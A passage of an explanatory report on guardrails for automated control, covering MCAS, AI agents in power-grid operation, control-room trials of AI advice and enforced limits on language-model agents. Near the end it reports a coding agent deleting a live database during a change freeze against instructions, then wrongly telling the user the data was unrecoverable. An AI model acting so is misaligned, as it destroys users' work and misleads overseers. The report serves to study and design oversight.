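EASA calls MCAS the main contributing cause of both accidents. KNKT lists nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), KNKT concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without other factors.

Maintenance was clearly one of these factors. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and investigators could not establish that mechanics had tested it properly after installation. The FAA says the existing test would have found the error. The previous crew's report was also incomplete, so the mechanics lacked their best clue. Better maintenance would probably have saved the Lion Air flight. But it might well have made no difference to the Ethiopian one, where the reading jumped after lift-off, which does not look like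 an error left by a bad repair.

The argument about the crews is harder to settle. Boeing told the House committee that its experts had expected pilots to manage repeated activations with familiar techniques, and the crew on the flight to Jakarta eventually did. The NTSB found, however, that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed in its design. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the board's report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it cannot show whether the accident crews flew well or badly. But a design that depends on pilots responding correctly within seconds is weak if all three crews respond differently.

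Training was also inadequate because the manuals did not mention MCAS. Pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising it. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches and still crashed, which suggests that knowing the procedure was not enough.

Boeing could do all of this without breaking a certification rule. Its safety analysis, *Stabilizer Trim System*, concluded that the design met all the applicable US and European requirements. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing supplied but no "noncompliances". The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

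### Testing other automated limits

Three of the four things a guardrail depends on failed here: the limit, the measurement and the fallback, which was the pilot. Engineers can test for each failure before an automated system enters service, whether it runs a fixed rule or an AI.

Engineers can test a limit by assuming that the system takes every permitted action in the same direction. An AI that adjusts a setpoint every five minutes acts 288 times a day. If its only limit were 0.5 °C per step, it could move the setpoint by 144 °C in a day. The hypothetical chilled-water plant avoided this by also restricting the setpoint to a fixed range of 6 to 12 °C. MCAS had a per-step limit but no fixed range. Engineers should also check what resets a limit, because a human correction should not permit the system to repeat the action.

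Engineers can test the measurements by feeding in the worst false reading that each sensor might produce. A simple check for implausible values would have rejected the Ethiopian Airlines sensor's reading of 74.5 degrees, since no airliner normally flies at such an angle. It might have accepted the Lion Air sensor's reading, which had a smaller error. Comparing the two sensors on each aircraft would have exposed both faults.

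If a person is the fallback, the test has to include the alarms and confusion that the real failure would cause. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every warning a fault can produce, and that cockpits show pilots which action matters most. The time available should allow for slow responses, including delays in deciding whether to intervene. The operators at the Japanese chemical plant, for example, phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI. After stopping the system, the person must still be able to undo what it has already done. The MAX's cutout switches made this harder because they disconnected the pilots' electric trim.

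## Power grids: checking AI actions before they are taken

Before grid operators make a change, they try to predict its effects by simulating it on a computer model of the grid. They can check an AI's proposals in the same way, whereas the pilots of the two 737s could only react after MCAS had moved the stabiliser. In most of the control rooms now trying AI, a person still decides, but since 2025 an AI in Switzerland has been activating reserve power without waiting for approval.

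### The limits and the N-1 rule

Each power line has a limit on how much current it can carry, because current heats the metal and a line that gets too hot sags or is damaged. Voltage at every substation has to stay within a certain range. Frequency has to stay almost constant, at 50 hertz in Europe, and it falls when customers use more power than generators supply.

All of these are state limits. An operator can open a switch or ask a power station for more output, but power then divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties.

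The N-1 rule adds that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. N stands for the full set of elements, and N-0 is the state in which all of them work. The rule exists because failures can spread. When a line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn.

To check whether a grid satisfies the N-1 rule, engineers have to remove one element at a time from a model of the grid and calculate the new flows. They cannot check this with meters because the rule concerns failures that have not happened.

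### An invented switching action

In this hypothetical example, three parallel lines bring 240 MW to a town. Line 1 has the lowest impedance, so it carries half the power, and lines 2 and 3 carry a quarter each. An AI detects that line 1 is 10 MW over its limit and suggests switching it off.

| Situation | Line 1 (limit 110 MW) | Line 2 (limit 130 MW) | Line 3 (limit 130 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 120, overloaded | 60 | 60 |
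| Line 1 switched off | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Line 1 off, then line 2 fails | 0 | 0 | 240, overloaded |

The switch costs nothing and removes the only overload. But if line 2 then failed, line 3 would have to carry 85 per cent more than its limit, so it would disconnect too and the town would lose power.

The grid did not satisfy the N-1 rule before the change either, because losing line 2 would have put 160 MW on line 1. But the switch makes the grid less able to withstand another failure. It lowers the amount the lines can carry while satisfying the N-1 rule from 165 to 130 MW, even though it raises the amount they can carry with no further failures from 220 to 260 MW. An AI that learned only from present overloads would take only the increase into account.

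A safer option is to leave line 1 on and have power stations in the town generate 75 MW more, so that the lines bring in only 165 MW. Engineers call this redispatch. It costs money, so operators are interested in switching.

### The "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions

RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid, has used competitions to test how well AI can operate a power network by itself. Each team submits an agent that controls a simulated grid through a set of scenarios. The agent can switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation and change the output of generators, but it can act on only a small part of the grid at each step. A line that stays overloaded disconnects automatically. A scenario ends early if the grid blacks out, which can happen many steps after the decision that caused it.

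The first grid, used in 2019, was small, with 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), which sets out the design of a later round. The 2019 winner used reinforcement learning, with imitation learning to give the agent a starting policy. In 2020 the grid grew to 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators.

One of the 2020 competitions had separate tracks for robustness and adaptability. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that teams from Baidu, Huawei, State Grid of China and Geirina took the top four places in the same order in both, although Baidu and Huawei had no background in the power sector. It also reports that training against an opponent, a program that attacks the grid, made agents more robust and eventually better overall. This training is a rough substitute for the N-1 rule,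 since repeatedly losing lines favors agents that leave spare capacity. But the opponent doesn't try every possible loss, as an N-1 check does.

#### Learning, simulation and fixed rules

The leading agents combined a neural network with fixed rules and a simulator. Typically, a fixed rule kept the agent from acting while every line was comfortably below its limit. When a line neared its limit, the network picked a shortlist of possible actions. The agent then tried each one in the simulator and took the one that left the most spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line. Other fixed rules handled routine jobs such as reconnecting a line after a fault.

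This arrangement limits the harm a bad suggestion can do, because the simulation will usually expose it. However, the simulation cannot recover a good action that the network left off the shortlist. The check was more reliable than it would be on a real grid, because the agents tested their actions in the same software that then carried them out, and only the forecasts were uncertain.

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) applies the method to a demonstration assistant that advises operators. The assistant suggests several switching actions, simulates them and runs an N-1 analysis of the resulting grid. A person then chooses among the actions. The assistant produced its recommendations in less than a second, so an operator could in principle use them in real time.

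#### Warning the operator

In the 2021 edition, agents also had to raise an alarm when they expected to need a person's help. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that an agent whose grid blacked out could still earn points if it had raised the alarm a suitable time beforehand. Each alarm used part of an "attention budget", which discouraged constant alarms.

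*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the two best agents completed 16 of the 24 test scenarios without a blackout. No operator could hand over a grid to a controller that failed in the remaining eight, though the scenarios were presumably harder than ordinary days. One of the two agents required less of the operator's attention and used its budget more cautiously.

An alarm of this kind signals that a person should take over from a closed-loop controller, and it is useful only if the agent can detect when it needs help. The survey describes one leading agent that raised the alarm when it could not solve an overload. That rule would miss the switch in the invented town, which solves the overload but leaves the grid one failure away from a blackout. Another agent combined rules with a neural network to decide when to raise the alarm. The competition scored the timing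 of the alarms, but no operator was there to respond, so it is unclear whether one could have saved the grid in the time left.

### Simulation before execution at TenneT

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, was among the first to put an AI-based tool for preventing overloads into a control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program that suggests how to arrange substations over the coming day. It covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, each of which can be split in half. The program relies on search and optimisation, and the team mentions machine learning mainly as a way to make it faster.

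The tool may split at most three of the nine substations at once. Even so, if each substation could be split in ten ways, there would be 87,691 permitted arrangements, and each arrangement would need a calculation for every hour of the day and every possible loss.

The tool therefore checks the grid twice. It first discards arrangements in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid, then checks all the rest under both N-0 and N-1, using a simplified calculation that is fast enough to cover them all. Among those that stay within the security limits, it favours ones that remain valid for many hours. It then builds plans for the whole day that trade lower line loading against less switching, and picks 20 to 30 varied ones. Finally, it runs these through a full calculation in the simulator that TenneT's operators already use, and displays the results.

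The full calculation matters because the simplified one leaves out voltage, but it tests only the plans that the simplified one has selected. Viebahn and colleagues list voltage as a possible future objective. They also say the tool should exclude switches that operators cannot control remotely.

The developers report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the suggested plans were significantly better than those operators usually consider. These are their own results, and they left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article.

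The first version in the control room had much less freedom than the full program. TenneT gave it a fixed shortlist of plans to test against each day's forecast, because calculating new plans every day took too long and operators would have had to understand an unfamiliar set each evening. The team planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. The shortlist acts as an action limit, since the tool can only recommend plans that people have already studied.

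Simulation does not protect against a wrong forecast. A plan can pass every check in the evening and fail the next afternoon if solar parks produce more than expected. Viebahn and colleagues call day-ahead data "usually flawed" and recommend testing plans again on live readings.

That requires faster software. A review for NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, found that simplified calculations were fast enough for optimising line loading, but full calculations were still too slow for use within the day. Progress may be quick. In April 2026, IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reported that a new TenneT platform had made standard grid security checks at least ten times faster.

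### Trials in control rooms

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed control-room study. It tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. All of them completed 11 small tasks in the control room, though some needed help. Their questionnaire answers gave a trust score of 69.2 out of 100. Usability scored 91.7, but only three operators rated it, and the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent results on the tasks.

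The tool offers a range of options with the evidence for and against each. The researchers expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection, but they did not test it, because none of the sessions included a poor recommendation. The study therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they would catch its mistakes. Experiments on explanations, covered in the next section, address that problem more directly. Operators sometimes skipped the last step of looking at the exact switches involved because they already knew them. Skipping it is sensible when the shortlist is familiar, but could become a bad habit if the shortlist keeps changing.

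This study was part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project covering electricity, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on its work up to September 2025, the project considers everything from full human control to full AI control. It has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, and built programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The testing described in the report takes place in simulators. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show an assistant with an alarm function much like the one in RTE's 2021 competition. The project's software continues as AINETUS, which its open-source host, LF Energy, lists at the "sandbox" stage.

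Other grid operators are also limiting AI to an advisory role. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as support for operators' decisions. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot in California in which a large language model helps process requests for planned maintenance. In 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff analyse the grid but does not intervene in its operation (VDE, 2026).

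#### Closed-loop control in Switzerland

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has given AI more autonomy, but over a narrower task. Its AI, the Optimizer Autopilot, predicts the gap between supply and demand and buys reserve power, known as control energy, to close it. Swissgrid (2026) says the AI decides how much is needed and activates it "fully automatically". The company put this version into operation between January and May 2025.

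The tool began in advisory mode, and operators hardly used it. Some were sceptical, and one objection was "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" Using the tool also took a lot of time, so Swissgrid brought in interns to help operate it until the automatic version was ready. Google's data-centre operators had likewise found advisory mode too much work.

Swissgrid's operators now oversee the process and regularly review the results, which lets them correct the AI later but does not stop a bad order from going through. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that manual reserves are used first, leaving automatic reserves for critical situations. If the AI orders too little, automatic reserves should therefore still be available to cover some of the shortfall.

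Neither account gives a maximum order size, a fallback rule or a count of human interventions, and both claim lower costs without figures. The Autopilot is good evidence that an operator will trust an AI with a live balancing task, but there is little public evidence about what limits the AI.

The AI also does a different job from GridOptions. It buys reserves and does not rearrange the network, so its record cannot be used to judge whether closed-loop switching would be safe. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes deployed switching tools such as GridOptions as still in "assistance mode", with the AI offering context and recommendations to a person.

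### Many operators with AI

A check on one company's AI may miss what happens when many companies use AI on the same grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated this at RAND, a US research organisation. Their model has generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much to take for groups of customers. The grid's overall score is

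aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |supply − demand|

where λ is large enough to make any mismatch costly. Demand here includes the power lost in the network. Each operator tries to improve its own payoff, which includes the same penalty for a mismatch.

At each step, the model picks one operator at random to change its plan. The operator chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(T × payoff), so it usually picks a good one but occasionally a bad one. A higher T makes the best option more likely. Some operators are also cut off from the network at random and have to keep their old plans.

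Tapia and colleagues gave some operators AI and tested one capability at a time. The AI could give an operator more frequent turns, halve the operator's risk of being cut off, raise its T, or let it consider every possible action while operators without AI could consider only those close to their current plan. The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type and ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps per run.

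Only the wider choice of actions led to the decline.

| Operators with a wide choice | Overall score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| A few | About −15,000 on average at the end |
| Many | Rises quickly towards 0, but more runs then fall towards −4.5 million |
| None | Settles at about −970,000 |

The wide choice helped at first because operators could move straight to a better plan, but it also gave them more ways to make a large mistake. If an operator has 100 harmful options and a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking each, it will pick one in about 1 per cent of its turns. If every operator has such a choice, a 1,000-step run will include about ten large mistakes. An operator restricted to small changes can make mistakes just as often, but the next operator can easily correct them.

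This can happen even when every operator in the model stays within its own limits. One generator cuts its output by a large but permitted amount, leaving the grid short of power. The next operator to act may be unable to make up the whole shortage within its own limits, or may make another mistake. In the baseline version of the model, runs that settled at the low score never recovered.

Operators can also overload a shared route without making any mistakes. Suppose the three lines to the invented town are all on and carry 120 MW, and two companies' AIs each request another 30 MW. Each request passes the N-1 rule on its own, because 150 MW is below the 165 MW that the lines can safely carry. Both together would raise the total to 180 MW, which breaks the rule. Somebody who can see the whole grid has to check the requests together, or count the first before checking the second.

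The RAND model cannot show this kind of overload because it has no individual lines that can fail. It also comes from a working paper without formal peer review, and the RAND team could not fully reproduce the published model it built on. The scores do not measure money or power, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a blackout is. The simulations do support a fairly specific warning about giving many operators a wide range of actions at once.

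Tapia and colleagues recommend limiting AI's range of actions, confining it to less critical parts of the grid, or adding human oversight. Their results best support limiting its actions. Operators without AI steadied the simulated grid because they could make only small changes, and a simple rate limit on an AI would have the same effect. The simulations did not include a person reviewing an AI's decisions. They also did not model confusion among operators, although RAND's popular summary says those without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' moves. Limits have a drawback here too, since the grid did much better with a few unrestricted AI users than with none.

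### NERC's position

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grids of the United States and much of Canada, so it could in principle require checks on AI actions. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focus on how AI could benefit reliability as the grid changes. They respond to questions the US Department of Energy asked after a presidential order of October 2023, well before an AI took over Switzerland's reserve power.

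According to an opinion post on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, NERC's cybersecurity standards mostly predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, but utilities are still not free to use AI wherever they want. If that is right, a utility remains responsible for what its AI does to the grid but has to work out for itself how the standards apply.

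## Control-room experiments on AI that explains its advice

An operator who has to approve an AI's action needs some way to judge it. Grid operators can simulate the action first, but some plants lack a simulator good enough for that. Another option is to make the AI justify the action before approval. Experiments in a simulated chemical plant suggest that AI advice helps people react faster. The evidence that it prevents errors is much weaker, and the experiments did not test whether people would notice bad advice.

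### What a justification should contain

A useful justification covers the proposed change, the evidence for it, its predicted effect, the uncertainty in that prediction, the relevant limit, and how to reverse the change. The table shows an example for the hypothetical computer room, where the operators want the air to stay at or below 26 °C.

| Part | Invented approval screen |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Raise the water setpoint from 7 to 8.5 °C in three steps, from 14:00 to 14:10 |
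| Evidence | Computers give off 85 kW, steady since 12:00; both room thermometers read 24.0 °C |
| Predicted effect | Room warms to 25.4 °C by 15:30 and settles at 25.5 °C; chiller uses less electricity |
| Limit at stake | Room maximum of 26 °C, leaving a margin of 0.5 °C |
| Uncertainty | Room will eventually pass 26 °C if the heat stays above 87.5 kW |
| Reversal plan | If the room reaches 25.7 °C, return to 7 °C in three steps; this works up to 95 kW |

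The uncertainty line may be the most useful one here. An extra 3 kW of heat would break the limit, so an operator who knows that more computers will start at 15:00 should reject the change. The AI may have no data on those computers, even though every reading on its screen is correct.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 92 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the others were staff who knew the process. Participants had an hour of training and then about an hour to deal with three faults.

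The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by importance, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had both of these plus AI advice. Comparing the third and fourth groups shows the effect of the AI advice.

In the first fault, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly. The third was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. During a flood of alarms, participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute test ended.

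*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a suggestion box that gave the AI group the cause of the fault, a short list of steps and an exact value for the control. The box also had an acknowledgement button that blinked whenever the advice changed. Participants carried out the steps themselves, so the AI was in advisory mode. The description mentions no reversal plan and no statement of how confident the AI was.

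### Faster reactions without clearly fewer errors

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared 23 people working without AI and 25 working with it. The table shows the average time participants took to complete the first step in the procedure, switching the affected control from automatic to manual.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
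| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. The AI could also identify a fault before the first alarm went off, which gave its group a head start. The faster reactions are therefore good evidence that early warning and advice together help, but they do not show that the explanation contributed.

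Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the groups with and without AI for any of the three faults. They counted it as an error if, for example, the tank pressure did not recover or the reactor got far too hot. The AI group had less serious outcomes in the nitrogen fault. The analysis included only 21 people from each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction in errors. A drop from six people making errors to three, for instance, could have been due to chance.

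Ranking the alarms was the only aid associated with a significantly lower error rate, and only for the cooling fault. The researchers ran 31 tests comparing those two groups, so one or two results could have been significant by chance. Still, a plant should probably fix its alarm list before buying an AI adviser.

The AI made little difference during the alarm flood, when operators would most need help, and may even have made things slightly worse. Amazu and colleagues define response time for this fault as the time until the temperature spiked, so longer is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report averages of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it. If they used the same definition, the AI group lost control sooner, although this difference was not significant either.

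Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier, more encouraging study of 32 graduate students, in which a support system for nuclear plants cut errors by 25 per cent. The system helped people identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, which is a narrower task than controlling a plant through a fault.

### Workload and awareness

In the experiment by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the two groups reported about the same overall workload on a questionnaire, and only frustration was significantly lower with the AI. The researchers still say in their summary that the AI can reduce mental workload.

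A later analysis of 41 participants, most of them students, used body measurements instead. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that pupils were about 8 per cent smaller in the AI group, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and the AI group had an extra panel to look at, so the difference in pupil size is fairly weak evidence of lower mental load.

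The researchers measured situational awareness in two ways. Participants rated their own awareness after each fault, and these ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Participants also answered questions during the task about what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to result, and the AI group scored lower. Abbas and colleagues likewise report lower awareness in their results, although they write in their summary that it increased.

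Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the full procedure took longer but understood the plant better. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Abbas and colleagues found that, within the AI group, participants who acknowledged more of the advice tended to have higher awareness, as did those who found the AI easier to understand. These are correlations in a small group, and the most attentive people may have done better at everything.

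These papers use the same simulator and faults, and their participants appear to overlap. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Problems with the approval button

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that participants often forgot to acknowledge the AI's advice, and that several did not notice at first that there was any. The acknowledgement button only recorded that they had accepted the advice. In a system where the AI waits for approval, a missed request would hold up the action, so designers need to decide what the plant does if nobody answers.

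One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An operator could approve an AI's action by accident in the same way.

Some participants followed the AI's short list and the full procedure at the same time. When the two seemed to conflict, they stopped using the AI. A justification that covers which steps of the procedure the AI left out, and why, could prevent some of this confusion.

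Abbas and colleagues propose a further version that would monitor the plant and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator is about to fail. It could then request permission to take over part of the recovery. This might help an overloaded operator, but the request would come when the operator was least able to check it. The operator's approval would therefore be a weak guardrail, and the action would also need an enforced limit.

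### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. An explanation could reduce this bias by exposing a mistake, or increase it by making the mistake sound reasonable.

Some invented figures show why overall accuracy is a poor test. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Correct decisions |
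|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85 |
| With explanations | 88 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 90 |

The operators make more correct decisions with explanations but also let three more bad changes through. If one bad change can wreck a reactor, the explanations have made the guardrail worse.

To measure this effect, researchers have to include some wrong advice and give it to people both with and without an explanation. The formaldehyde experiment did neither, because the comparison group received no advice at all and Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's control values as ideal. TenneT's study of its grid tool did not include a poor recommendation either. None of these experiments can therefore show whether explanations reduce or increase automation bias.

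The formaldehyde experiment offers some indirect evidence about whether participants checked the AI's advice. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions than at the full procedures. Some people looked only at the AI's advice, while others compared it with the procedures. Favoring the suggestions could be automation bias, or a sensible way to save time when the advice is good. Many participants instead preferred the procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time.

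Trained operators might behave differently. They know more about how a plant can go wrong, but they may also have seen the AI be right hundreds of times. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, which used 23 students, says licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit because of their shifts and training. TenneT used its own senior operators, but only eight of them.

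*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic setting, a replica of a grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers looked for participants with substantial expertise in handling grid failures. Because of COVID restrictions, each participant worked alone with the AI, without the colleagues who might question a bad recommendation in a real control room.

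### Persuasive reasons, true accounts and checkable claims

A reason can persuade an operator without being true. A language model could write that the heat load has been steady since noon without using any load data. Even if the statement were correct, it might not have influenced the recommendation.

A true explanation describes the calculation that produced the advice, and the formaldehyde AI provides part of one. Its main component, a dynamic influence diagram, combines the plant's physical equations with probabilities to predict the next ten minutes. It identifies a fault, then looks for the actions with the best expected result given that fault. The fault shown on the screen therefore did affect the advice. The exact control values come from neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the screen doesn't show how the networks calculated them.

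An explanation can accurately describe the AI's calculation and still name the wrong fault, because the calculation itself can be wrong. In the nitrogen fault, the diagram initially identified the control valve as the cause. It identified the failed supply only when it re-evaluated the readings ten seconds later.

Software can check some of an AI's claims even if nobody understands how the AI reached them. In the pressure-control fault, the diagram gave a recommended nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and the neural network's output was 5.6. The software shows the network's number only if it lies inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows just the range. But an error in the diagram's equations could make the range wrong.

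The invented approval screen also contains such claims. The room settles at the water temperature plus one degree for every 5 kW of heat, so at 87.5 kW it settles at 8.5 + 17.5 = 26 °C. A separate program could verify that figure and compare the stated heat load with the meter reading before the operator sees the request. The operator could then concentrate on information the program lacks, such as the computers due to start at 15:00. A program that checks claims cannot detect one the AI left out, so the operators should decide in advance which items are required.

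### Reversal plans and the Finnish report

Industrial users in Finland want justifications too, according to the Finnish technology news site ETN. It reports on a market survey by the IT company Advania about the data networks that connect industrial equipment. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, says users first want to know what the AI is going to do, why, and what the risks are. They then make the change themselves or let the AI do it.

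Lindfors adds that before an AI makes a change, it should present a plan for reversing it. He compares this with the double checks at some critical sites, where a second expert has to review a colleague's change. The demand for a reversal plan seems to be his own view, not a survey result. ETN does not say how many users took part, and Advania has a commercial interest in the subject. Lindfors knows of no industrial site in Finland where an AI changes the network without human approval.

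Finnish organisations already use AI for other important work. Traficom's *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026), a survey by the country's transport and communications agency, covered organisations critical to national supply. Its appendix, *Liite* (2026), reports that 29 per cent of respondents who used AI did so in tasks critical to their core business. There were only 54 respondents, and the agency calls the results indicative.

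Changes are often easier to reverse on a data network than in a physical process. A network engineer can usually restore the old settings from a saved copy. Restoring an old setpoint does not immediately cool a room, and switching off MCAS left the 737 MAX's stabiliser where MCAS had moved it. A plan for a physical process therefore has to state what will trigger a reversal, how long it will take, and when it will be too late.

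The nitrogen fault illustrates the timing problem because the backup supply took two minutes to start, and the tank's pressure kept falling in the meantime. The AI therefore also recommended reducing the pump's power to slow the fall, then returning the pump to automatic control once the pressure had recovered. If a change cannot be reversed, the approval screen should show this, and the operators could require a second person's approval.

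Lindfors expects companies to start with tasks whose possible consequences they can manage, and to relax the limits as the AI proves reliable. He also wants bad changes to be reversed automatically. In his longer-term vision, monitoring would detect the harm and another AI would restore the network. For a physical plant, a fixed trigger such as 25.7 °C is easier to test and does not depend on either AI detecting a problem.

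## Language-model agents: written instructions and enforced limits

Operators can write a rule such as "return the setpoint to 7 °C if the room reaches 25.7 °C" into a few lines of fixed logic or into a language-model agent's instructions. Only the fixed logic enforces the rule regardless of what the model does.

A language model receives its instructions as text, along with sensor readings, log messages and its own earlier replies. From these it calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text and picks one. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), a prompt changes those probabilities but does not intervene once the model starts generating. An operator can therefore use a prompt to request a behaviour but not to guarantee it. The paper is about AI in settings such as therapy and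 schools, but this point applies equally to an industrial plant.

Suppose an agent is instructed to stay within a limit but still breaks it in 1 of every 10,000 commands. If it sends a command every five minutes, it will break the limit about once every 35 days. A range limit enforced outside the model would block all the out-of-range commands.

He and Yu (2026) warn in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that untrusted text in a system log can lead an agent away from its constraints. Written instructions are still useful because they can cover things that are hard to program, such as avoiding large changes just before a shift handover. Ramnauth and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between breadth of coverage and strength of enforcement.

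### One pump command through a restricted interface

Agents act by calling tools, which are programs the model runs by giving their names and input values. An agent with a general command line can do anything its account permits. A restricted tool interface offers only a few narrow actions and checks each request.

In the hypothetical chilled-water plant, an agent asks to raise the speed of pump 2 from 60 to 80 per cent because part of the computer room is getting too little water.

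| Stage | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Identity and permission | The interface confirms that the request comes from the cooling agent, which may change pump speeds but not chiller settings |
| Allowed equipment | Pump 2 is on the agent's list; pump 1, which is under repair, is not |
| Value and rate | 80 lies within the range of 40 to 90 per cent; the interface splits the change into four steps of 5 points, five minutes apart |
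| Current plant state | The readings are less than 30 seconds old, the outlet valve is open, and no operator has adjusted the pump in the past hour |
| Simulation | A model predicts that the pressure across the pump will rise from 2.0 to 3.6 bar; the limit is 4.0 |
| Approval | The operator sees the request and the prediction, and accepts |
| Execution | The interface writes 65 per cent to the PLC, reads the value back, and checks the plant again before each later step |
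| Log | The interface records the request, the readings, the result of each check, the operator's name and the value it read back |
| Reversal | If the pressure reaches 3.8 bar, fixed logic returns the pump to 60 per cent at once |

The simulation can catch errors that the range check misses. In a closed circuit like this one, pressure rises with the square of the pump's speed, so 80 per cent gives 2.0 × (80/60)² = 3.6 bar. A request for 88 per cent would pass the range check but give 4.3 bar.

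The operator's approval must apply only to the command that the operator saw. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system for trapped-ion experiments in which a tool call can reach the hardware only with an authorisation token tied to the call's exact contents. In the pump example, a token for 80 per cent would not work for 88 per cent.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, describe a working interface with most of these stages. It controls a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that conditions very dry air, using commercial equipment of the kind found in industrial dry rooms. The interface checks, in order, whether the setpoint is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has changed anything recently. It also limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and requires a wait between changes.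 The limit on total change is the kind that MCAS lacked. If a command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses.

Unlike that interface, the fault-recovery system in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation stage. Its agents propose a recovery plan and test it on a model of the plant. Fixed checks then compare the plan with the interlocks and operating limits. If no plan passes within a set time, a separate safety system takes over, because the fault may get worse while the agents revise their plan. The paper reports that small language models found valid recoveries quickly enough for two simulated processes, a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

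### Two incidents in software operations

Two incidents in software operations in 2025 show what can happen when an agent has more access than its task requires. Neither involved an industrial plant.

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

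The freeze and the order to show changes first were only instructions, and no barrier kept the agent out of the production database, the one in live use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Separation is an enforced limit, because an agent with no access to the production database cannot delete it. Masad also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything.

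The agent said afterwards that it had "panicked". Models generate such explanations when asked, so they are poor evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

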